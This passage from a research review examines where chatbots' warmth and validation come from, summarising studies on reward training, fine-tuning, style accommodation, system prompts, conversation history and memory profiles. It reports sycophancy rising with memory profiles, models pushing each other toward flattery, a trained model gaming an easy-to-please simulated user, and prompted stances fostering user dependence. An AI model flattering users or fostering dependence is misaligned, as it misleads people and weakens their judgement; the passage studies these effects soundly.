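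Of the 500 training scenarios, 250 involved a simulated user who wanted praise, empathy, a listener or agreement that they weren't at fault. In the other 250, the user wanted advice, analysis or help with self-reflection. The model could have learned to be relational only with the first group. But the standard simulated user often responded well to general encouragement even when it didn't address the user's hidden goal, so a model can earn a good reward from such users by being kind to all of them.

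The results were different with a stricter simulated user, which rewarded only replies that addressed its goal. The model trained with this user scored 66.4 on the standard benchmark with the thinking step and only 19.8 without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a stricter user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. The comparison also implies that some of the original success came from the first simulated user being easy to please.

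Context also played a part in the training. The model was trained with instructions that it was chatting with a friend, was good at making the friend feel better and should keep the conversation "warm and natural". The simulated user was usually troubled or distressed. The model may therefore have learned to be warm with such instructions and such a user, without becoming any warmer when answering a question about spreadsheets. Wang and colleagues did test casual conversation, where the best version's score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, but the simulated user's emotions still determined the score. Their tests of mathematics, programming and instruction-following measured ability, not tone.

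Ibrahim and colleagues' training examples covered technical and factual requests, so their results are more useful for judging whether training can make a model warm in general. RLVER is better evidence that a reward can produce relational language without warm examples to imitate.

### Is imitation enough?

In *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to chat like people in Chinese private messages and measured the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately.

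Their supervised fine-tuning used 16,436 examples, each containing a message and a decision about when to send it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model according to a checklist covering style, consistency, timing and other qualities. A judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, applied the same checklist to 100 test conversations per model. The strict pass rate below is the share of valid conversations that met every checklist item. The social-emotional score, from 0 to 1, covers behaviors such as noticing emotion, offering comfort before solutions and respecting boundaries.

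| Measure and model | Before | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pass rate, 9B model | 0% | 13.0% | 18.4% |
| Strict pass rate, 27B model | 16.0% | 19.0% | 39.0% |
| Social-emotional score, 9B model | 0.789 | 0.970 | 0.945 |
| Social-emotional score, 27B model | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.996 |

Reinforcement learning made both models more human-like by the strict measure, but their social-emotional scores fell slightly. At that stage, the 27B model improved most in the rhythm and conciseness of its messages. All of the 9B model's social-emotional improvement came from imitation. The 27B model's social-emotional score was close to the maximum from the start, so neither stage could raise it much.

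Being human-like and being relational are different goals here. The checklist penalises an "assistant tone", and Song and colleagues note that therapist-like language can sound false between friends, so a model could improve its score by dropping a stock phrase of sympathy. The dip after reinforcement learning might reflect such a change, or it might be noise, since there were only 100 conversations per model.

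Together with RLVER, these results suggest that the stage of training matters less than the examples and rewards used in it. Reinforcement learning greatly increased praise and empathy when the reward depended on the user's feelings, but had little effect on social-emotional behaviour when the reward covered many other qualities. Supervised fine-tuning made models warmer with some examples and was designed to make them colder with others. To explain a particular chatbot's tone, one would need to know what was in its examples and what earned a high reward, as well as whether it went through SFT or RLHF.

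### What developers say they train for

Developers rarely publish their training data, but they do say something about the tone they want. Marks and colleagues say that some of Claude's tone is intentional, writing that Anthropic trains it "to respond warmly and empathetically".

When OpenAI made GPT-5.1 "warmer by default" in November 2025, it said it had heard from users that AI should be "enjoyable to talk to" as well as smart. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo linked the new models' training to "a more natural, conversational tone" and acknowledged that one default personality couldn't suit everyone.

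OpenAI lets users change ChatGPT's default tone. *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (Axios, 2025) reports that an update added personalities including "Friendly", "Professional" and "Efficient" to earlier ones such as "Cynic" and "Listener". In December 2025, after some users complained about the tone of GPT-5.2, OpenAI let people choose more or less warmth and enthusiasm, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

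ChatGPT's personality settings probably work by adding instructions to the context, since retraining a model for every user would be impractical. If so, two people could use the same weights and get noticeably different amounts of relational language. A user who has chosen the friendly personality can't treat ChatGPT's warmth as evidence of how OpenAI trained it.

A company's stated aims also don't show how much its training changed. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.1 is warmer than GPT-5, but this doesn't explain where the relational language GPT-5 already used came from. Ibrahim and colleagues' results make it plausible that a modest number of warm examples could produce such a difference, but OpenAI may have used another method.

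In Anthropic's account, Marks and colleagues say that training is "far from the full story" of why assistants seem human, because human-like behaviour appears to be the default for models that learned from human writing. They say Anthropic wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. Human-like behaviour here includes expressions of joy and distress as well as kindness, so their claim doesn't establish that warmth in particular is the default. An assistant can also be curt and still human-like, and the replies used for cold fine-tuning show one way a developer could try to make such an assistant.

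## How far do the user's message and the system prompt set the tone of the reply?

A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so if a chatbot comforts one user and answers another curtly, the difference must come from the context or from randomness in how the software picks words. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of context on a finished chatbot without knowing how the developer trained it. These measurements can't show whether the model learned to respond this way in pretraining or in alignment training.

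### Three ways context could act

The simplest possibility is that the model continues in the register (the level of formality and emotion) of the text it is given. Most texts keep the same register from one paragraph to the next, so a good predictor of text would follow a chatty message with a chatty reply.

Context could also influence the tone of a reply through accommodation, people's mostly unconscious habit of adapting their speech to the person they are talking with. Linguists usually explain this habit by social goals, such as getting on with the other person. A model could learn the pattern from written conversations without having any such goal.

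Finally, a model may infer from a message what kind of reply the user wants. Someone who reports a death in one flat sentence probably still wants sympathy.

These possibilities can predict different replies. If a user sends an angry complaint, continuation and accommodation predict a somewhat angry reply, while inference predicts an apology. Much relational language complements the user's tone instead of matching it, since people answer distress with reassurance. Evidence that models copy a user's style is therefore only indirect evidence about relational language.

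### Do models copy the user's style?

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested the base and aligned versions of eight Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. They gave each model at least five turns of a conversation from a collection of everyday dialogues, film scripts or radio interviews, and had it write the next turn for one of the speakers. This let them compare the model's reply with what the speaker originally said and with a random line from the same collection.

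For function words such as pronouns and articles, they measured the match between two turns as

match = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the shares of each turn that the words make up. If pronouns are 10% of one turn and 6% of the next, the match is 0.75.

In 44 of 48 combinations of model and collection, the model matched the previous turn better than a random line did, averaged over nine classes of function word. In 79% of the combinations, the model reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than the original human speaker had.

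The base models generally copied more than the aligned ones, though the aligned models repeated more names. Blevins and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from pretraining, which rewards a consistent style because it uses whole documents, often by a single author. This continuation explanation also fits their finding that, on most measures, a model's first reply resembled the earlier turns of the speaker it was playing more than the other speaker's.

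Some of the copying is only apparent. In one dialogue a customer says "I will take ten", and the original shop assistant offers "some baby's breath" to go with the flowers. The base version of Llama 70B asks "Do you want them delivered?" The model's reply matches the customer better on quantifiers (words like "some") simply because it contains none. The researchers cut every reply off at 40 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how aligned models behave at their usual reply length.

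Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked at real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in eight languages. The score for a given kind of word is

P(reply contains it | message contains it) − P(reply contains it)

For example, if 40% of all replies contain a negation but 61% of replies to messages with a negation contain one, the score is 0.21. The table gives the results for English.

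| Who is replying to whom | Function words, average | Negations | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to users | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People to each other, everyday dialogues | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| People to each other, technical support | 0.020 to 0.022 | 0.011 to 0.012 | 0.103 to 0.104 |

ChatGPT adapted to users' function words about twice as much as users adapted to its function words, and three times as much for nouns. This was true in every language studied, with no consistent change during a conversation.

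The figure for nouns is hard to interpret because someone who asks about a file needs an answer about the file. Length could also raise the scores. If long messages tend to get long replies, both will contain more words of every kind even without any adaptation.

As Blevins acknowledges, these conversations can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of alignment training. The earlier experiment suggests that pretraining is enough to produce this sort of copying and that alignment training usually weakens it. If so, alignment training doesn't make chatbots more relational by strengthening this copying.

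Neither study counted thanks or sympathy, but one exchange in the earlier paper includes thanks. In it, Gemma 27B plays a customer who has just been told by a shopkeeper which shelf the medicine is on. The base version writes only "Thank you", while the aligned version writes "Great" and asks the price. The base model's thanks fit the situation without copying anything the shopkeeper said.

### Do models adjust to the social setting?

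People also change how they speak to suit their listener and their goals. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, models played pairs of unequal status, such as a school principal and a teacher. The researchers first measured how each role used eight types of word when talking to someone in the same role. They counted a speaker as coordinating on a type of word if, in conversation with the other role, its usage was closer to that role's norm than to its own.

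Llama, Qwen and Phi models coordinated on six or seven of the eight types on average. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 coordinated on about four, the number expected if their usage were equally likely to fall nearer either norm. In human conversation, the person of lower status tends to adapt more. The models' averages differed in the same direction, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The GPT models responded to status in another way, through their pronouns. People in charge tend to say "we" more and "I" less. When GPT-4.1 played the lower-status speaker, "I" and similar words made up 2.32% of its words, compared with 1.66% when it played the higher-status one. "We" and similar words made up 2.94% in the lower-status role and 3.66% in the higher-status one. The same model can therefore respond to a social role on one measure and show little response on another.

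Zhao, who found that models hedged where people used compliments, also tested whether politeness varies with the speaker's goal. In each story, a character gives feedback on work of known quality. Some versions say the character wants to be informative, to make the other person feel good, or both, while others mention no goal. The model chooses what the character would say by combining "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". People who want to be both honest and kind about bad work tend to choose "wasn't terrible".

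The large models, including those without alignment training, tended to make choices similar to people's. The correlation was 0.66 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and 0.73 for the aligned version. For Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.66. Pretraining alone can evidently teach a model a good deal about when to soften a judgement.

The stories with no stated goal test the model's default. If alignment training makes kindness the default, an aligned model's choices in these stories should resemble its choices when the goal is to make someone feel good. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of choices.

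| Model | Base version | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.19 | 0.10 |

In all three, the aligned version's default was further from pure kindness. The correlation did rise in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.71 to 0.78, but that model's choices bore little relation to people's anyway. This is only weak evidence against the training explanation, because the model was choosing a stock phrase for a fictional character and none of the phrases expresses thanks or sympathy.

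The models also adapted the feedback to the goal when they wrote it in their own words. Evaluators compared a reply written for the stated goal with one written for a different goal, and preferred the matching reply 75% of the time when a model had written both and 66% of the time when people had. But the prompt stated the goal, so this shows that models can follow a description of what a speaker wants, which chatbot users seldom provide.

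### When more context does not help

Describing the relationship between two people doesn't necessarily make a model's tone more like a person's. *Examining the Role of Relationship Alignment in Large Language Models* (Altenburger, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) first analysed about 665,000 public Facebook comments. It found, for instance, that women expressed more emotional support and thanks than men, and older people more than younger people.

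The researchers then had Llama 3.0 70B write comments on 10,000 posts and used a classifier to compare their tone with that of the original comments. The model matched the original tone moderately well when given only the post. On average across the tones, when the original comment scored 1% higher, the model's comment scored about 0.43% higher. Also giving the model both people's ages and genders and the closeness of their friendship lowered this figure slightly, to 0.41. For emotional support, it fell from 0.31 to 0.28.

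Altenburger and colleagues estimated 64 associations between social facts and tone, such as the link between friendship and self-disclosure. Adding the extra details significantly changed 21 of these associations in the model's writing, moving four closer to the human pattern and 17 further from it. Friendship was the biggest problem, apparently because the model gave it too much weight.

A possible reason is that ordinary text rarely labels the people in a conversation as, for example, friends aged 68 and 40. Their relationship shows in how they write, and the model may already infer it from the post. The researchers suggest that the model may simply answer a funny post with a funny comment, which would again be continuation.

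The comparison isn't entirely clean, because even the prompt without details told the model to comment in a way that suited the relationship, which it had to infer. It is also hard to judge how good a figure of 0.43 is, since two people commenting on the same post wouldn't have exactly the same tone either.

Some of the generated comments contain relational language that the post hardly calls for. Under an advertisement for a children's summer camp, one person joked about sending a 46-year-old with anger issues. The model thanked the poster for sharing the opportunity and added "You're always so thoughtful to think of others, love you!"

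### What AnthroBench shows about conversations

The study of real ChatGPT conversations didn't count relational language, and in the other experiments the model played a character. AnthroBench, Ibrahim and colleagues' test of human-like behaviour, counts relational behaviours in chatbots that talk as themselves, although the user is simulated. It covers 14 behaviours in four categories: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of internal states, and relationship-building.

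The researchers wrote 30 opening questions for each category. Gemini 1.5 Pro adapted each question to eight scenarios, two each for friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning, which produced 960 opening messages. In one life-coaching version, "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" became a message from a burnt-out user who remembers when life was more fun and asks what the chatbot enjoyed as a kid.

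Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the user in a five-turn conversation from each opening with each of four chatbots: Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Three judge models checked all 4,800 replies from each chatbot for 13 of the behaviours. Each judge gave three verdicts per behaviour, and the most common one counted. A behaviour was recorded as present if at least two judges found it. The remaining behaviour, first-person pronoun use, was measured with a simple count.

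Validation and first-person pronouns were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of every chatbot's messages. The friendship conversations contained the most human-like behaviour overall, even more than the life coaching conversations.

The comparison between domains is good evidence that context matters, because each chatbot's weights stayed the same and every opening question appeared in every domain. It doesn't show which feature of the context mattered, because a life-coaching message differs from a trip-planning one in topic, emotional content and the help the user asks for.

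The overall frequencies are less informative because the scenarios often invited validation. In one, the user shares an achievement, hoping for celebration and support. The opening questions alone don't explain why validation was so common, since three-quarters of them were aimed at something other than relationship-building. But even the plainest scenarios concerned holidays and birthday presents, so the test doesn't show how often a chatbot validates someone with a purely practical request, such as for a spreadsheet formula.

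The simulated user is another limitation, although crowdworkers rated it 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots. As a check, Ibrahim and colleagues varied the user's personality in conversations with GPT-4o. GPT-4o showed only slightly more relationship-building with a user who was going through a difficult time and wanted validation than with the others. With a sceptical user who challenged its advice, relationship-building was still more common than claims about internal states, personhood or a body. This looks more like a general tendency of the chatbot than a response to the user's manner, but the check covered only one chatbot and used the same topics, which already invited kindness.

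Empathy and validation, the behaviours closest to relational language, were among the hardest to judge. Pairs of human raters agreed on empathy only 56% of the time and on validation 70%. Random errors would tend to hide differences between domains, while a judge that labelled every reply about burnout as empathetic would exaggerate those differences.

A tighter test would keep the question the same and change only the user's tone. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly -- Until It Does Not* (2025) tries this with 52 questions, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version. In one neutral version, the user asks whether justice is harsher for people from minorities. In the positive version, the user asks whether this isn't obvious, and in the negative one, the user calls the idea dubious. These versions differ in what the user believes as well as in tone, so a warmer reply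 to one of them could reflect agreement with the user rather than a response to tone. Questions without a disputed claim would avoid this problem.

### Do human-like behaviours build up within a conversation?

For nine of AnthroBench's 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening turn. This is a good reason to test more than one turn, but it isn't evidence that the behaviours build up. Suppose a behaviour has the same chance *p* of appearing in every turn. Among five-turn conversations that contain it, the share in which it appears in the first turn is

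*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)⁵)

If *p* is 10%, about 24% of first appearances come in the first turn and 76% come later, even though nothing has changed during the conversation. Later turns account for more than half of first appearances whenever *p* is below about 48%, and most of the 14 behaviours were rarer than that.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that chatbots were more likely to show human-like behaviour in a reply if their previous reply had shown it. The chatbot may have been continuing its own earlier style, but both replies also belonged to the same scenario, which could produce the same result. Suppose half of all conversations are emotional, with validation in 80% of replies, half are practical, with validation in 20%, and no reply influences the next. Validation would still follow 68% of validating replies and only 32% of non-validating ones, because a validating reply probably belongs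 to an emotional conversation. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to edit a chatbot's earlier reply and see whether the next one changes.

The researchers suspect that similar alignment training made the four chatbots alike, but they haven't tested this against base models. All four chatbots also answered the same openings from the same simulated user, which would make their behaviour more alike whatever their training. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro simulated the user instead, the order of the four categories stayed the same for the two chatbots tested, so the result doesn't depend on one simulator, though it could still depend on the openings.

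### Instructions that ask for relational language or forbid it

A system prompt can change relational language even when the user's message stays the same. *Who Cares?* (Branch and Covaci, 2026) describes two assistants on GPT-5.2 that received the same three messages. One had instructions to be warm and to acknowledge the user's feelings before offering practical guidance. The other had instructions to be clear and task-focused, with no emotional language or "relational cues".

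| User's message | Reply with the warm prompt begins | Reply with the neutral prompt begins |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in crisis asks the chatbot to stay with them | "I'm really glad you told me this." | "Your message indicates acute distress and possible risk of self-harm." |
| Someone says the chatbot sounds like their daughter and asks it to visit | "It sounds like you're wanting comfort and company right now." | "I am a computer assistant, not your daughter" |
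| Someone asks about a rejected application | "I'm sorry you're dealing with that" | "Paste the rejection notice text" |

The practical help was much the same in each pair. For example, both replies to the person in crisis recommended emergency or crisis services and offered to help write a message to someone the person trusted. The neutral prompt removed the sympathy even in this case, where the user's message invited it most strongly.

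Branch and Covaci lightly edited the replies and published one per message, so the examples can't show how reliably the prompts work. They also didn't include an assistant without instructions about tone. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.2's usual style is closer to the warm replies or the neutral ones.

In AnthroBench, Ibrahim and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with two nearly opposite system prompts and with neither. In one prompt, they told the model that it could validate users' emotions, express empathy and develop friendships, and that it had feelings, a body and a personal history. In the other, they told it that it had none of these abilities or traits. Gemini showed more human-like behaviour in all four categories with the first prompt than with neither, and substantially less with the second. A few lines of instruction could therefore move its behaviour in either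 direction from the default.

The researchers used these two versions to check whether people notice what AnthroBench measures. They randomly assigned 1,101 adults to talk to one version for 10 to 20 minutes about one of the eight scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot's human-likeness on a five-point scale, giving the version with more human-like behaviour an average of 4.00 and the other 3.25. They also described their chatbot in a short paragraph, and a language model estimated how strongly the wording implied a person. The median description of the first version was about four times as likely to imply a human as a non-human, compared with three times for the second.

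This supports AnthroBench as a measure of human-like behaviour overall. It doesn't show that relational language caused the difference, because the prompts changed all the behaviours together. A chatbot that agrees to go for a run may seem more human than one that doesn't, regardless of how kind each one is.

Instructions don't control every aspect of conversation so well. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), partners took turns describing ambiguous shapes so that the other could pick them out. Pairs of people soon settled on short names, and their descriptions shrank from about 20 words to 6 while accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. Pairs of one person and GPT-5 started at 54% accuracy and were still at only about 70% in the final block.

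In a second experiment, researchers prompted GPT-5 to use analogies, to keep its descriptions short, and to shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages became as brief as people's, and 59% of its partners took it for a human, compared with 12% under the default prompt. But GPT-5 still didn't adapt to its partners as well as people do. These pairs remained less accurate than pairs of people and reused fewer of each other's words.

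The study of unequal speakers had a similar result when it tested direct instructions about coordination. GPT-5 coordinated most when instructed not to, on almost five of the eight types of word, compared with about four when instructed to coordinate highly. It is hard for both people and models to match someone's use of articles and prepositions on request. Thanks, sympathy and reassurance are much easier to describe in an instruction, and a model can add or omit them without changing the rest of its answer.

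## Does relational language build up with conversation history and stored memory?

A chatbot writes about half of a conversation's history itself, so its training can affect later replies through the context. If alignment training leads it to open its first reply with sympathy, that sympathy becomes part of the context for its second reply. The second reply may then be warm because of the model's weights, the user's messages or the first reply, which the weights helped to produce.

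Any buildup of relational language over a conversation affects what a comparison between models measures. If researchers give a base model and its aligned version the same five-turn history, they measure only how the weights affect the next reply. If they instead let each model write its own replies from the start, they also measure any effect of those earlier replies.

### How one reply could influence the next

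Suppose a chatbot offers reassurance in 30% of replies when its previous reply had none, and in 60% when its previous reply had some. If 30% of its first replies are reassuring, the figure rises to 39% for second replies and about 42% for third ones, but it never passes 43%. More generally, if *a* is the rate after a plain reply and *d* is the increase after a reassuring one, the long-run rate is

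*a* / (1 − *d*)

or 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 in this case. Feedback of this kind builds up quickly and then levels off. It also magnifies the effect of training. If training raises *a* by 10 percentage points, the long-run rate rises by about 14.

Chatbots repeat empathic tactics from one reply to the next more often than human supporters do. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,719 replies that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat gave to people seeking support, using the empathic tactics described by Gueorguieva and colleagues. When a model used a tactic, it used the same one in its next reply 50–56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters.

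Part of that gap reflects how often the models use each tactic. They gave advice in 64–89% of replies, and a tactic that appears in 80% of replies will recur 80% of the time even if no reply affects the next. Zhan and colleagues therefore compared how often a tactic appeared after replies that had used it and after replies that hadn't. The models used it much less often after replies that hadn't, while for people the previous reply made little difference. As with AnthroBench's turn-by-turn results, though, differences between conversations could produce this pattern even if no reply influenced the next.

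The repetition also depends on training. When Zhan and colleagues rewarded a small model both for empathy and for using different tactics from the previous turn, it repeated tactics 26.3% less than before, and its empathy scores rose.

In-context learning is a likely mechanism, since a chatbot's own earlier replies could act like URIAL's sample answers. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in models working through mazes, online shops and other multi-step tasks. They examined attention, the importance a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. When writing the tenth token of a reply, for example, the models attended heavily to tokens near the tenth position in their earlier replies. As the history grew, their attention to their own replies increased, but their attention to the user's messages did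 not. A model that imitates the layout of its last reply might also imitate its sympathetic opening, but attention patterns alone don't prove copying, and none of these tasks called for kindness.

Editing the history gives firmer evidence that earlier replies matter. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced all of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write its final reply again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score on tasks such as coding and mathematics rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller test, the rise was almost the same whether the placeholder was short (0.069) or as long as the original reply (0.068), so the length of the history doesn't explain the improvement. Replacing a single reply usually changed nothing. Li and colleagues didn't score tone, so it's unknown whether the models also became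 curter after a history of curt replies.

Tone spreads between models that talk to each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When both debaters were copies of one model, the conversation drifted towards a style characteristic of that model. When they were different models, each usually moved part of the way towards its partner's style. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 tended most strongly to make their partners more flattering. The partners' weights hadn't changed, so the extra flattery came from their context, but that context reflected another model's training.

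Ko and Geiping also cite an extreme case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model, the discussion moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy matched the other's positive tone and slightly strengthened it. A human user with a practical question would normally interrupt this loop.

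### What the user disclosed earlier

What a user said earlier can also affect a reply after the subject has changed. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user disclose personal matters at different depths, from public facts to emotional vulnerability. The conversations moved through these depths differently but ended with messages of the same depth. The researchers scored replies from four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 behaviours from ELEPHANT, AnthroBench and a third test, INTIMA, which covers companionship.

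The route made a significant difference in 119 of 832 comparisons, or 14.3%. It most often affected whether the model accepted the user's view of the situation, in 18 of 32 comparisons, and it affected relatability in 11 of 32. Changing only the order of the disclosures made a difference in 6 of 832 comparisons, but changing their depth and duration together did so in 85 of 416. The models seem to respond more to the total amount of intimate disclosure than to its timing.

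These effects faded slowly. Just after deep disclosure, 38 measures differed significantly from those in a conversation that had stayed shallow, and 30 still did after four shallow turns. By then, the median effect had fallen to 58% of its original size. If it shrank by the same proportion each turn, it would lose about 13% per turn and halve in about five turns.

In one conversation, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then moved on to practical matters. Several turns later, the user said they needed to find a project rubric, and the model's advice included "If searching starts another panic attack, stop, ground yourself". A user who had never mentioned panic attacks got only scheduling advice.

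Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with human supporters and found that all eight showed more empathy and validation. As disclosures became deeper, validation changed in a significantly different way from the human pattern in four models, compared with seven as disclosures became shallower. One human supporter, after reassuring someone anxious about a test, just asked "What was your score?" when the conversation turned to the result.

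The models wrote their own replies in these conversations, so more intimate disclosures from the user probably led to more sympathetic replies in the history. The lingering effect could come from either the disclosures or the replies.

### A stance that outlasts its instructions

If conversation history sustains a tone, the tone should persist after the developer removes the instruction that first produced it. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) tested this with small open models from the Qwen and Yi families. Relational positioning is where a reply places the chatbot among the people in the user's life. A reply scores 0 if it directs the user towards other people and 6 if it presents the chatbot as the user's only support. Warmth doesn't affect the score, so a reply can say "I'm here with you" and still score low if it also suggests messaging a sister.

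Chen used system prompts to establish two stances, one that encouraged dependence on the chatbot and one that set boundaries. Chen then replaced both prompts with a generic one and continued the two conversations with identical neutral messages. To measure the stance at any point, Chen copied the conversation, added a neutral test message, scored the reply and discarded the copy so that the test couldn't affect later turns.

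The two stances stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. The effect levelled off by about the sixth turn and didn't grow after that, even in conversations of up to 36 turns. Shuffling the turns that had established a stance didn't remove it. When Chen added turns that shifted the stance, deleting them restored the earlier level, but leaving them in place and continuing the conversation barely moved it back. If only the last reply mattered, as in the simple feedback example above, the stance would have returned to normal within a few turns, so these models must have been responding to more of the history.

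The effect appeared even with a generic system prompt. When a model was given a conversation in which the user already depended on the assistant, it continued in that role. It also encouraged people to seek help from others when given a conversation in which human supporters had done so. This fits the continuation explanation described earlier.

Chen's measurements are reliable only at the extremes. Human judges agreed well on extreme replies, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, but no better than chance on intermediate ones. To test whether more context would help, Chen had language models score 84 intermediate replies. Their scores differed by an average of 1.07 points when they were given only the reply, 0.98 with the user's last message added, and 1.06 with the whole conversation. Chen suggests that the text alone isn't enough to score these replies, because the same words may harm someone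 who is isolated but not someone with close friends.

There is also a statistical reason for the low agreement. Alpha is roughly

*V* / (*V* + *E*)

where *V* is the variance of the replies' true scores and *E* is the variance of the judges' errors. If half the extreme replies score 0 and half score 6, *V* is 9, so an alpha of 0.82 implies an *E* of about 2. If the intermediate replies are spread evenly over scores of 2, 3 and 4, *V* is only 0.67. Equally careful judges would then reach an alpha of about 0.25. Judges may therefore agree less in the middle partly because the replies there are so similar.

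This limits what the study can show about ordinary relational language. Thanks and mild reassurance would probably fall in the middle of the scale, where the scores mean little. Chen's term for the effect, "lock-in", may be too strong, because in another test relational positioning kept 46% of its initial effect, compared with 58% for the user's preferred topics and 78% for facts about the user. The stance also hasn't been tested on real conversations from companion apps, which would be the most relevant test.

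### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used conversation histories from 38 students at US colleges, who asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions for two weeks. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries and 34,416 tokens.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten situations adapted from Reddit posts. In each, Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The models answered under four conditions:

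- with no earlier context;
- with a student's real history;
- with a memory profile, a set of notes about the student that a model had extracted from that history;
- with a synthetic history of the same length, made of unrelated conversations that ChatGPT had generated.

GPT-4o labeled replies as sycophantic if they didn't at least suggest that the user had done something wrong. Its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

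| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with real history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

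The changes are in percentage points, so a memory profile raised Gemini from 30% to about 75%. They come from a regression that allowed the effect to vary with gender and politics, which means they are strictly estimates for the eight of 38 students who were neither men nor liberals. However, the researchers found no significant differences between the groups.

Synthetic history also made some models more sycophantic, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. It contained nothing about the user, but ChatGPT wrote it, so it may have given the models a long series of agreeable answers to imitate. GPT-4.1 Mini itself wrote the replies in the real histories, yet those histories affected it no more than the synthetic ones did. The Llama results need particular caution because the model produced gibberish with many histories, and the researchers had to exclude 55% of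 the synthetic histories and 38% of the real ones.

Sycophancy in this study is only a proxy for relational language, because a chatbot can sympathise with a user and still tell them to apologise. The study also limited replies to 75 words, which left little room for reassurance. Jain and colleagues name style, tone and affect as subjects for later work.

The differences between models are still informative about training. Every model received histories from the same students, but Gemini changed a great deal and GPT-5.1 did not, even though it had plenty of room to become more sycophantic. The effect of history therefore depends on the model's weights. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.1 to resist this influence after the GPT-4o episode, but differences in size or pretraining could also explain the result.

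### Why a short profile can matter more than a long history

For three of the five models, a memory profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. This may be partly because Jain and colleagues supplied the profile in a prompt that told the model to personalise its reply. Memory extraction may also contribute. Across three memory systems and five models, *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports more sycophancy with stored memory than with the original chat history, and attributes much of the increase to extraction. A summary might keep the user's opinions but leave out the assistant's objections to them.

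*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) measured something closer to relational language. The researchers gave nine models short requests for advice, with and without a description of the user's age, education, personality and other traits. They picked the descriptions at random and didn't tell the models how to use them. A judge model then compared the two replies.

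The judge found more emotional validation in the personalised reply 65.8% of the time on general advice questions and 63.8% of the time on questions about whether the user had behaved badly. A figure of 50% would mean no difference. Evidently, a profile can make a reply to the same question more validating. If ChatGPT had stored notes about Ron, the stressed user in OpenAI's announcement, those notes could have made its reply more validating as well as supplying his name.

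The same personalised replies validated users' feelings more but also challenged their assumptions more, so agreement is an unreliable proxy for kindness. On the general advice questions, the personalised reply was the more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 26.8% of the time.

Kelley and Riedl had removed the personal background from the questions, so the profile was often the only information about the person asking. A profile might add less to an ordinary message that already describes the user's life. They also tested whether neutral text would have the same effect as personal details. This test didn't measure validation, but it found that demographic details alone made Qwen3 235B more open to the user's opinion in a debate, while neutral text did not.

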